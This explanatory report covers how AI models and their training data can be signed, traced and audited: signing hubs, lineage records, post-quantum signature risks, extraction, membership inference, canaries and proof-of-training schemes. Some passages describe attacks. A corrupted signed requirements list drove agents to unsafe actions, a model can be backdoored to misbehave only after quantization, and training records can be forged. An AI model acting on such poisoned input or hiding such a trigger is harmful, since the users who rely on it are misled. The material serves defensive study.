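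NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF names Google's Kaggle as another hub that has integrated signing.

Hugging Face offers an older form of signing in which publishers manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues, citing research published in 2023 and 2024, report that fewer than 2% of models on the platform used it. The 2024 study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three software registries. The figure predates OMS, so it is a poor guide to how many models are signed now.

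Ordinary software has had signing tools for much longer than models and datasets have, and most of it is still unsigned. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion code commits (recorded changes to a program). Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the certificate-based family that includes Sigstore. Registries' rules seem to make a big difference. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures. Python's registry made them optional, received few, and dropped support in 2023, partly because users could not verify many of those it received.

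Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could make signing the default when someone uploads a model, with the hub vouching for the user's login. Many more models would probably be signed as a result. Each signature could also become weaker evidence, because anyone who took over an account might be able to sign as its owner.

### Whose claims to believe

In CoSAI's claimant model, each signed statement is someone's claim, and the claimant need not be the developer. A hub can sign a statement that it scanned a model for malware, and an auditor can sign one that it measured a score of 80% on benchmark B. These are separate attestations about the same hash.

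The consumer then writes a policy, such as accepting a model only if D signed the files and one of two named auditors signed the score. No central authority has to decide which developers deserve trust. If one of the auditors turns out to be careless, the consumer removes it from the policy, and models whose scores only that auditor signed fail the next check.

CoSAI borrowed the idea from engineers who build transparency logs. The engineers' version also includes a verifier, a party that can find out whether a claim is true, but CoSAI says little about who that would be. For the claim "these are the files D released", the verifier is D, which watches the log for releases it never made. For the claim "trained without dataset X", there may be no verifier outside D, so D is unlikely to be penalized for lying.

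CoSAI also lists intellectual property protection as a benefit of signing. If D signs everything it releases, an impostor can't easily pass off another model as D's. This works only if users know that D signs everything and treat a missing signature as a warning. Passing off D's model as one's own is easier because the signature sits in a separate file, so someone who copies D's weights can delete D's signature and add their own. But D's log entry would still carry the earlier date. That is evidence of who copied whom, which a fingerprint like GhostSpec can't supply.

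CoSAI wrongly claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails. If anything, a signature on a defective model would help the injured party prove who released it.

### Joining signatures into a lineage

OpenSSF's library signs the finished files, and CoSAI says future releases aim to support signed records of how those files were produced. Such a history needs a record for each production step and a way to link the records, usually by including each record's hash in the next. Suppose D signs one record when it cleans a dataset, another when it trains a model on the result, and a third when it fine-tunes the model. If D later edits the first record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the second. Updating the second record to match changes that record's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the third.

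*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that does this automatically. A small program runs beside each stage of production and hashes every input and output. The stage runs inside a secure enclave, whose key signs the record, and the record goes into a public log. Before the next stage accepts an input, a verification service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with known good values. It then checks the enclave's evidence that the earlier stage ran as intended, and traces the input's ancestry as far back as the user's policy requires.

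Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning two kinds of fairly small model, one for general language tasks and one for ranking search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of producing manifests. They call these tests preliminary and concede that hardware attestation is still difficult for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The overhead could be quite different for a frontier training run on thousands of GPUs.

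A chain of hashes is also much better at exposing edits than omissions. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas would reveal undeclared ingredients, but it can do so only in the stages it monitors. If D mixes dataset X into another file before the first monitored stage, the log will contain a valid hash of the mixture under whatever name D gave it.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes to extend the chain as far as individual answers. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is an individual submission and not a standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026. The chain has up to five links:

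1. a signed hash-tree root covering every training document
2. a signature on the weights, which refers back to the first record
3. if someone quantizes the model, a record tying the new file to the original
4. a deployment record that ties a new signing key to the weights on a particular server
5. a signature on each answer, covering the answer, the customer's request and the time

An auditor works backward from an answer. Sharif's procedure for a full audit begins with the same check used on any answer, which includes testing that its timestamp is recent. The recommended limit is five minutes, so an auditor who followed the procedure literally would have to reject almost every answer. A revision could easily fix this.

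Confirming that the right model wrote the answer would be harder, because the last key signs whatever the provider's software sends it. A company that forwards its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did, could sign Claude's answers with its own key, and every link would verify. To prevent this, the key has to stay inside hardware that also runs the model. The draft has a field for hardware evidence, so the draft's strength depends on what goes into that field.

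A promotion gate is a program that automatically checks a model or dataset's attestations, scans its files and requires safe formats before letting it into an organisation's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems. The format matters even for signed models. CoSAI gives the example of a policy that rejects models in pickle, a format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file.

How strict a gate can be depends on how many artifacts come with evidence. At Hugging Face's old signing rate, a gate that required signatures would have rejected at least 98% of models. A more practical rule would require them only from publishers known to sign, such as NVIDIA. This would also catch someone replacing a signed model with an unsigned one.

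### Signed datasets and wrong labels

A developer can sign a dataset the way it signs a model, with a manifest that lists a hash for every file or document. Users can then confirm that the data has not changed, and D can prove that a given document was in the collection. A plain hash tree can't prove that a document is absent, so Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt a structure from systems that publish messaging users' encryption keys, such as WhatsApp's. Each document has exactly one possible place in the tree, so D proves that a document is missing by showing that its place is empty. A secret key scrambles the places so that the proof doesn't reveal what else is in the set. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

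This proof is much stronger evidence than D's statement that it trained without dataset X, but it covers only exact bytes. If D changes one character of a document, the document's hash and place in the tree change, and the original will pass as absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues also point out that D may not have trained on the data it committed to. They suggest addressing this with proofs of training or secure enclaves, both discussed later.

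*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the metadata, signed or not. Of 3,338 datasets in its sample, 96.5% had no licence file. Some may state a licence elsewhere, such as in the hosting site's label, but those labels are often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and compared the licences. On popular hosting sites, it found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%.

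Such an error can pass from one signed record to the next. Suppose a researcher releases a dataset for non-commercial use only, and somebody uploads a copy labelled "Apache 2.0", a licence that allows commercial use. D copies the label into its manifest and signs it. A company verifies D's signature and repeats the label in its own signed record. Both signatures are valid, but nobody granted that licence. Sharif's draft has a yes-or-no field for this kind of statement, recording whether all the training data is licensed, and the party that signs the record fills it in.

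D should therefore check the label before signing it, and record the evidence for it. The manifest could include a hash of the original licence text and the place where the author published it. An auditor could also sign its own finding about the licence, as the claimant model allows.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) supports checking before signing, with an experiment on AI agents that hand work to each other. One agent extracted a list of requirements, signed it and passed it on. When the experimenters inserted a false line into the material before signing, the share of gpt-oss-20b runs ending in an unsafe action rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 of those unsafe runs, the signed list was corrupt. The paper recommends taking requirements only from an authenticated source, or having the extracted list confirmed before the agent signs it.

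### Valid signatures, misplaced trust

A thief who steals D's long-lived private key can sign anything as D until users learn to reject that key. Sigstore's ten-minute certificates are the usual remedy, since a key is of little use to a thief once D has stopped using it. But an attacker can still target D's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, where some maintainers control hundreds of models. So D also needs to protect its login well and watch the log for signatures it did not make.

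Under Sharif's draft, consumers must reject every answer signed with a revoked key, including genuine answers signed before the key was stolen. If each answer were independently dated, consumers could keep the earlier ones.

Attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that resemble those of well-known organisations, and such an impostor can get a valid signature for its own account without stealing anything. A user therefore has to check that the signer is exactly the identity they expect, and should learn that identity from somewhere other than the page that hosts the model. IBM's website, for instance, gives the IBM email address that must appear as the signer of a Granite model.

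Developers can also sign a bad model in good faith. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. If nobody had noticed, the company could have signed the damaged model as usual. Google explicitly assumes that the training infrastructure is sound when it describes what signing achieves.

In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the attackers altered the software while the company was building it, and the company's ordinary process then signed the result. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what leaked signing keys can do, but it better illustrates tampering before signing. Short-lived certificates would not have helped. If a model were tampered with in this way, signed records of earlier steps, as in Atlas, might show where it happened, and testing the finished model might reveal the damage.

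Quantizing or fine-tuning a model produces new files that D's signature doesn't cover. Under CoSAI's approach, whoever alters the model signs the new files and refers back to the original. The new signer, not D, vouches for that link, and anyone can name a famous model as the original. On Hugging Face, 29.6% of models carry a tag naming their base model, which is the same kind of claim without a signature.

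A user who has the original weights and the same tool can often check quantization by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, provided the method is deterministic. Sharif's draft also records how far each layer's numbers moved, which exposes unusually large changes. This record would miss a type of attack that the draft itself cites, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. In that attack the conversion can be done correctly, with rounding errors of ordinary size, so the user has to test the quantized model itself. Fine-tuning is harder to check because repeating it takes the data, the settings and a lot of computing power. A user without those has to compare weights instead.

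### Records that must outlast their algorithms

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December raise the question of how long any of these signatures can be trusted. The announcement named no algorithm, so it does not establish that any signature scheme is affected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the flaws break the affected standards or only weaken their mathematical assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition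 for everyone.

A large quantum computer could break ECDSA P-256, Sigstore's default signature scheme, so model signing would eventually have to adopt another. Sharif's draft uses the same scheme. Sharif acknowledges the problem but leaves the replacement to a later version, naming ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, as the likely successor.

Moving to the new scheme is fairly simple for everyday downloads. D signs its current models again, and users update their software. A signature on a download only has to resist forgery until the user has checked it. Encryption has to hold for longer, because an eavesdropper can store today's messages and read them if the encryption is later broken.

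Records meant as evidence are harder to protect. Suppose D commits to its training data in 2026, the signature scheme breaks in 2031, and a copyright case reaches court in 2036. By then D's signature alone would prove little, since someone could have forged it after the break and backdated it. Sigstore's certificates and log receipts also depend on signatures, so they could be forged too if they all used the broken scheme.

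Preserving D's original signature is better than having D sign the old record again in 2027, because a new signature would show only what D was willing to state then, perhaps with the lawsuit already in view. To preserve the original, an archivist bundles the record with its signature, certificate and log proof, hashes the bundle, and has an independent service sign the hash and the current date with a post-quantum scheme. The court can then see that the old signature already existed in 2027, when forging one was still infeasible. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, specifies a format for such renewals, which can continue for as long as someone maintains them.

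Each renewal has to come before the old scheme breaks, and the public may learn of a break late, so there is reason to start early. A log operator could do much of the work at once, because one post-quantum signature on the root of the hash tree, dated by an independent party, would cover every entry beneath it. This relies on the hash function staying sound. If it weakened, someone who had kept the original files would have to hash them again with a newer function.

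Post-quantum signatures are also bigger. An ECDSA P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, and a mid-strength ML-DSA signature takes 3,309. The difference is trivial next to a model of many gigabytes. But if a provider signed its answers, as Sharif's draft proposes, a billion answers a day would produce 3.3 terabytes of signatures instead of 64 gigabytes. The provider could avoid most of that data by signing one hash-tree root for a large batch of answers, though customers would have to wait for the batch to close.

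Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants operators of national security systems to be able to swap algorithms easily. This is sensible for signed records too, given the attack on HAWK described earlier. For a record that has to last decades, D could sign with two unrelated schemes and ask users to check both. One could be SLH-DSA, another NIST standard. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, but its security depends only on a hash function.

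## What can a finished model reveal about its training data?

If D never made a signed list of its datasets, a novelist who suspects that D trained a model on her book can examine only the finished model, or perhaps only its answers. Training leaves traces because it raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. The effect is slight for most text, but for a few passages it is so strong that the model can reproduce them, which researchers call memorization.

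### Getting the text back

Extraction means prompting a model so that it reproduces memorized text. In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it continues with the other 50. The simplest version needs only the model's outputs and uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

Greedy decoding misses much of the training text that a model can reproduce. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation was correct except for the closing punctuation, so it failed the test for an exact match. But the exact text had a probability of 0.143, so ordinary random sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts.

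A researcher who can see token probabilities can compute that figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given everything before it. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.001, which requires a high average probability per token, at least about 0.87 (a geometric mean).

The researchers also count near misses, which are continuations within five token edits of the original. There are too many to score one by one, and estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Beam search needs much less computation. It extends the 20 most probable partial continuations one token at a time, and the researchers then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that fall within five edits. This sum is a lower bound on the true total. For the *Gatsby* passage it is 0.716, five times the probability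 of the exact text.

The main test used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. These are the shares that Cooper and colleagues extracted from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

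On 5,000 passages from articles that postdate the training data, the rates stayed near zero.

Extraction rates were far higher for *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 2 70B yielded 4,324 passages, about 39% of those tested, though 1,606 of them counted only because near matches were accepted. Often these differed from the original by as little as the spacing around a dash. But a famous novel with many copies online is close to the best case for extraction.

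Investigators can usually examine less of a commercial model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to recover books from four commercial models using only their outputs, and not all of the attempts succeeded.

### Text that a model could guess

A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" reveals nothing about its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages, including a run of dates in December and a list of US presidents, that models completed word for word even after researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a small OLMo model and finds that licences and other boilerplate made up much of what the model could complete.

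So extraction needs a false-alarm rate, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a way to set one. They collect N control passages that resemble the suspect passage but that the model can't have trained on, such as newer Wikipedia entries. They score all of them in the same way and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1).

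If the suspect passage were unseen text from the same source as the controls, p would be 5% or less at most 5% of the time. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible p is 1 in 5,001.

Longer completions are stronger evidence that a passage was in the training data. When OLMo 2 32B had to supply 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of training passages, but the false-alarm rate was 1.84%, so predictable text would account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single control passage that turned out not to be new text.

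In the same paper, Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books. They took four from Books3, a collection that Meta used to train Llama, and paired each with a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and used the highest score among its remaining passages as the threshold for memorization. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They found almost no memorization of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

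These percentages depend on access to token probabilities. The thresholds are as low as 10^-27, and nobody could produce a passage that unlikely by sampling. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be reproduced exactly. The book test also has no certified false-alarm rate, because it compares against one newer book by the same author rather than a random sample.

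### Membership inference

Since most training text can't be extracted, researchers also look for weaker traces. Membership inference uses statistics to test whether a model was trained on given data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version for classifiers, including ones trained on hospital discharge records.

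The basic test for language models uses the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. A low loss means the model predicts the text well. A refinement called Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since any model predicts repetitive text well. These tests need token probabilities. To set the false-alarm rate, the tester scores text that the model did not train on and chooses a threshold that only, say, 5% of it passes.

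The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched the training and unseen texts by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could, then confirmed that a classifier with no access to the model couldn't tell the two sets of texts apart.

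The best methods, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached an average AUC of 0.68. If the scores for training texts and other texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 5% of training texts. The average AUC for methods that need no labelled examples rose only from 0.56 on models with 1 billion parameters to 0.61 on models with 32 billion.

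Older studies often reported better results because their unseen texts were newer than their training texts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the training texts in one such benchmark with older Wikipedia passages, so that the model had trained on none of the texts. The method still scored 0.7, so it was detecting the age of the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can beat published methods on flawed benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues removed their own matching, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, and some of the changes were decreases.

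Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger method that needs a lot of computing power in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 small models on different random halves of a dataset to compare how a model scores a text when it is in the training data and when it isn't. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training but reached about 0.8 when a model went through the data ten times. Of the 1,000 texts that the method flagged most strongly in one model, 287 were not in the training data. The other 713 were, but a text that can be detected can be impractical to recover, since even the most extractable of them would have taken some 230,000 attempts to reproduce.

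### Adding up weak signals

A novelist has more than one paragraph to test. Dataset inference pools the scores of many texts, and Maini and colleagues describe a version for language models. The novelist supplies published passages and a private set of comparable unpublished ones, such as drafts. An arbiter with access to token probabilities then proceeds as follows:

1. Split both sets in half.
2. Compute many membership scores for the first halves, and fit a formula that best separates published from unpublished passages.
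3. Apply the formula to the second halves, and use a t-test to see whether the average gap is larger than chance would produce.

The t-test sets the false-alarm rate. With about 1,000 passages, the method gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of the Pile, a public training set. It raised no false alarms when neither set was in the training data, though a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation.

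Pooling works because averages vary much less than single scores. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between the two sets, which is too small to judge a single passage. With 1,000 passages on each side, the standard error of the gap is 0.045, so the same gap is four standard errors. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues likewise conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when it combines multiple documents.

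Pooling amplifies a bias in the comparison as much as it amplifies a real signal. If the drafts are slightly rougher than the published text, and that alone shifts the scores by 0.18 standard deviations, the test will show a difference of four standard errors even for a model that never trained on the book.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a variant that uses only the model's outputs. This variant fails if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect data.

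### A comparison that nobody can make

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better matching is not enough. To accuse D fairly, the novelist has to know how often the test would flag her book by mistake, which is the probability that a model trained on all of D's data except her book would score just as high.

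To estimate this, she would have to train such models and test them. She doesn't know what else is in D's data or how D trained, and even if she did, she couldn't afford the training. Testing the existing model on other people's books wouldn't give her the false-alarm rate for her own. Suppose her book is so conventional that half of all models trained without it would still predict it easily. Other books might never trigger the test, which would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero when the rate for her book is 50%.

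Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem, because publishing a text affects what other web pages say. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of her books would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

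The argument also limits the extraction test with matched controls, because the test's guarantee covers only a passage drawn in the same way as the controls. A novelist who picks her own book has not drawn it at random. But Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long, distinctive text as sound evidence. The probability of matching fifty tokens of original prose by chance is negligible because the text could have continued in so many other ways, provided the accuser used few prompts and did not put the answer in them.

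I don't expect better statistics to turn ordinary membership scores into proof, but a weak score may still be a good reason to ask D for its records.

### Strings chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues offer a way around their own objection. A publisher can draw a random string, called a canary, from a large set of possible strings and hide it in a web page before anyone collects the page for training. Later the publisher ranks every string in the set by the probability that the model gives it. If the set has M strings, then

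false-alarm rate ≤ k/M

for the rule "accuse D if the canary ranks in the top k".

This bound doesn't require training any models. Only k of the M strings can rank in the top k, whatever D's model is, and if the model has no connection to the draw, the publisher's string is no more likely than any other to be among them. The strings that the publisher didn't draw provide the comparison that was missing for the novel. A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so the chance of a top-ten rank by accident is at most 1 in 100 million. If a billion strings are too many to score, the publisher can estimate the rank from a random sample, though the result is coarser.

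Ranking needs token probabilities. If the model writes out the whole string unprompted by any part of it, outputs are enough. (Secret marks in the wording of a text, discussed earlier, rest on the same idea of randomness that the owner controls.)

The bound holds only if the string is drawn at random and doesn't influence other text, so a meaningless string is better than an invented name. As with planted replies, the publisher should also commit to the string in advance. The method can't help a novelist whose book came out years ago. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't make detection likely, because D may strip hidden text from web pages, or the model may not memorize a string that appears once.

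### Traces of training order

A random training order can serve the same purpose as a random string. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models retain data seen late in training better than data seen earlier. If D shuffled its data and recorded the order, it can test whether a rival's model descends from its own. D takes a sample of training examples and computes the rank correlation ρ between their positions in training and the probabilities the rival's model assigns them. The correlation should be positive if the rival's model is a descendant.

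An independent model has no way to reflect D's shuffle, even if it trained on the same texts. The false-alarm rate therefore follows from a standard formula,

t = ρ √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of examples. A correlation of just 0.02 over 100,000 examples would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models and got p-values of about 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases.

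This is strong evidence that a model came from a particular training run, and it works on models whose weights are hidden. But it needs D's ordered data and token probabilities, or estimates of those probabilities from many outputs. It also can't show that D's list of data is complete, because traces of the declared data don't rule out additional, undeclared data (Liu and Sharma, *Training Witnesses*, 2026).

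### Finding data and failing to find it

If a model reproduces a rare random string, that is very strong evidence that the string was in its training data, because almost no model trained without the string would produce it. Failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that it was left out. In the near-verbatim study, even the most sensitive method failed to extract 97% of passages known to be in OLMo 2's training data. Someone who gave a passage a 50% chance of being included should lower that to about 49% after the method fails to extract it.

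Testing thousands of passages helps only if the investigator knows how much of that kind of text a model tends to memorize. The amount varied widely among the four books from Books3, from more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* to almost none of *Killer Instinct*. An investigator who relied on extraction would have wrongly concluded that Meta had not used *Killer Instinct*.

A negative result can be informative when a test nearly always detects data that was used in training. Shi and colleagues report AUCs close to 1 for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, on 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. If D's model showed no sign of GSM8K, that would be some evidence that D left it out. But those results come from models whose training is public, and D might have trained differently or reworded the problems. To support a claim like "trained without dataset X", D would do better to record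 the training run in a form that allows exclusion queries, which the next section covers.

### How the text got there

A positive result shows that the text, or something close to it, reached the model, but not how it got there. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests which correctly flag a training example often flag its close neighbours too, so they can't reliably identify which one the developer used. The matched extraction test has the same limit by design when it allows for edits, because it then shows only that a near-copy was in the training data.

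If D's model recites a page of the novel, D may have trained it on a pirated copy, a licensed edition or a fan site that quotes the page at length. D may also have trained it on answers from another company's model that had memorized the page. Weaker evidence has even more possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarize their books, which it might have learned to do from Wikipedia.

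When a model reproduces a canary, a unique string hidden in a publisher's page, this rules out coincidence but doesn't show where the developer got the page. If another site copied the page and the developer collected only that copy, the model may reproduce the string even though the developer never visited the publisher's site. The developer's statement that it took nothing from that site would then be true. To check this, the publisher would need the developer's record of what it downloaded and from where.

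## Can a training run be proved by recording it and re-running parts?

A developer that wants to support a claim about its training data can record the run as it happens and later let somebody repeat parts of it. This is possible because training is a long series of small, well-defined steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of data, works out how to change the weights to predict that batch better, and moves them slightly in that direction. In the simplest form,

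W_(t+1) = W_t − η g_t,

where W_t stands for the weights before step t, g_t is the gradient (the direction in which the error on the batch grows fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Anyone who has the weights before the step, the batch and the code can re-run the step and compare the result with the recorded weights. This check is a replay.

Replaying part of a training run requires more than the saved weights. Most training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, a random-number generator, a schedule for the learning rate η and a position in the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that leaving out any of these can change the course of the run, even if the saved weights look plausible.

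Replaying a whole run takes about as much computing power as the training did. As Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), a government that audited developers this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Practical schemes therefore replay a small part of the run and, for the rest, rely on evidence that takes less computing power to check.

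### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the design that most later work builds on in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could show that it had done the training, and a company that outsourced training to strangers' computers could check their work. The procedure has six steps:

1. The trainer draws the starting weights at random from a declared distribution, or starts from a model that has its own proof.
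2. During training, it saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights to see whether they fit the declared distribution.
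5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. For each epoch (one pass through the data), it selects the Q largest moves.
6. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, re-runs the k steps on the recorded batches, and accepts the result W′ if its distance from the recorded weights W is at most a tolerance δ.

Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to cause unusually large changes in the model's weights, so they had the verifier, who could replay only part of a run, choose the intervals where the weights changed most. Their test runs had 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the trainer saved a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier replayed one interval per epoch, the verifier would repeat a tenth of the training computation, and the trainer would have to store 2,000 copies of the model.

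The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs never match exactly. To see how large it had to be, Jia and colleagues measured how far a replay ended from the original, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, the fraction was 0.001 after replaying one step. After replaying the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, it was 0.955, almost as far as an unrelated model would be. Comparing the end points of two long runs is therefore useless, and the verifier has to compare short stretches.

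Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. They argued that a forger who has only the finished weights would have to work backwards to a believable starting point, and that this takes no less computation than working forwards.

The claim did not hold up. Forgers can build records that pass the check with less computation than training takes, according to the summary of later literature in *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026). The check has to tolerate the noise in honest replays, and that tolerance can also let some forged records pass. The forger also supplies the data and settings along with the checkpoints, and the verifier can practically replay only a few intervals. Failing a well-calibrated replay is still strong evidence against the trainer, but passing one is weaker evidence of honest training than the original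 paper suggested.

### What a sound test has to check

Researchers repeatedly proposed defences and then found ways around them. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to break this cycle in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. They looked for properties that a genuine training record has and that a forgery must lack if it takes no more computation than the original training. They excluded forgers who use more computation than that, because such a forger might as well train a model.

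Their answer has two parts. If the forger rigs the training algorithm, the path of the weights depends less on the data than it does in honest training. In symbols,

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′),

where D and T are the data and the path in an honest record, D′ and T′ are those in a forged one, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the forger instead makes up the data, the data won't resemble real examples. A sound test therefore has to establish that the path depends on the data and that the data is realistic.

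Mutual information is too hard to estimate for a path through millions of dimensions, and the data may be private. Chang and colleagues avoid both problems by having the verifier build artificial data. The verifier searches for examples that make the declared algorithm follow a stretch of the recorded path, trains new models on those examples, and tests them on real data. If the new models do well, the record is probably genuine. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose record produces the most accurate new models.

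In experiments, this test resisted the forgeries that had beaten earlier schemes. Its theoretical support assumes that forgers can't find a way to train the model with less computation unless they use the stolen weights. It also assumes that constructing data to produce a chosen update takes at least as much computation as running the update. Both assumptions are plausible but unproved.

The test is also designed for ownership disputes. It wouldn't help much with D's claim to have trained without dataset X, because artificial data could look realistic whether or not X was in the real training set.

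### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took on the harder problem of showing which data produced a model. In an ownership dispute, it may be enough that forging a training record takes more computation than training the model. But a developer hiding its use of a dataset might be willing to use more computation than that, so their scheme has to deal with any forgery that is computationally feasible.

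It starts by tying the run to the dataset before training. The developer hashes every item and combines the hashes into a seed,

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_n) ‖ r),

where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the starting weights, the order of the data and a set of validation examples to hold out.

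Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same final weights, because the forger would have to choose the data before knowing the weights at each step and so could not tailor the data to them.

The verifier still has to check that the developer followed the declared order. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define memorization as

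M(d, W) = average loss on the validation examples − loss on d.

M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then to fade. The verifier takes a 1% sample from each segment of the data and looks for the checkpoint where M peaks. If the record is accurate, that peak should come at the checkpoint right after the segment. Membership inference on a finished model is much weaker, partly because most of these traces have faded by the end of training.

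Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, where the pattern was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. The new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training, though replaying suspicious segments takes more.

The memorization test can also limit how much declared data the developer could have skipped. Skipped examples behave like validation examples, so if 10% of validation examples have a jump in M below a certain level, about 10% of skipped examples should too. If the developer skipped half of a segment, at least about 5% of that segment should fall below the level. If only 1% does, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

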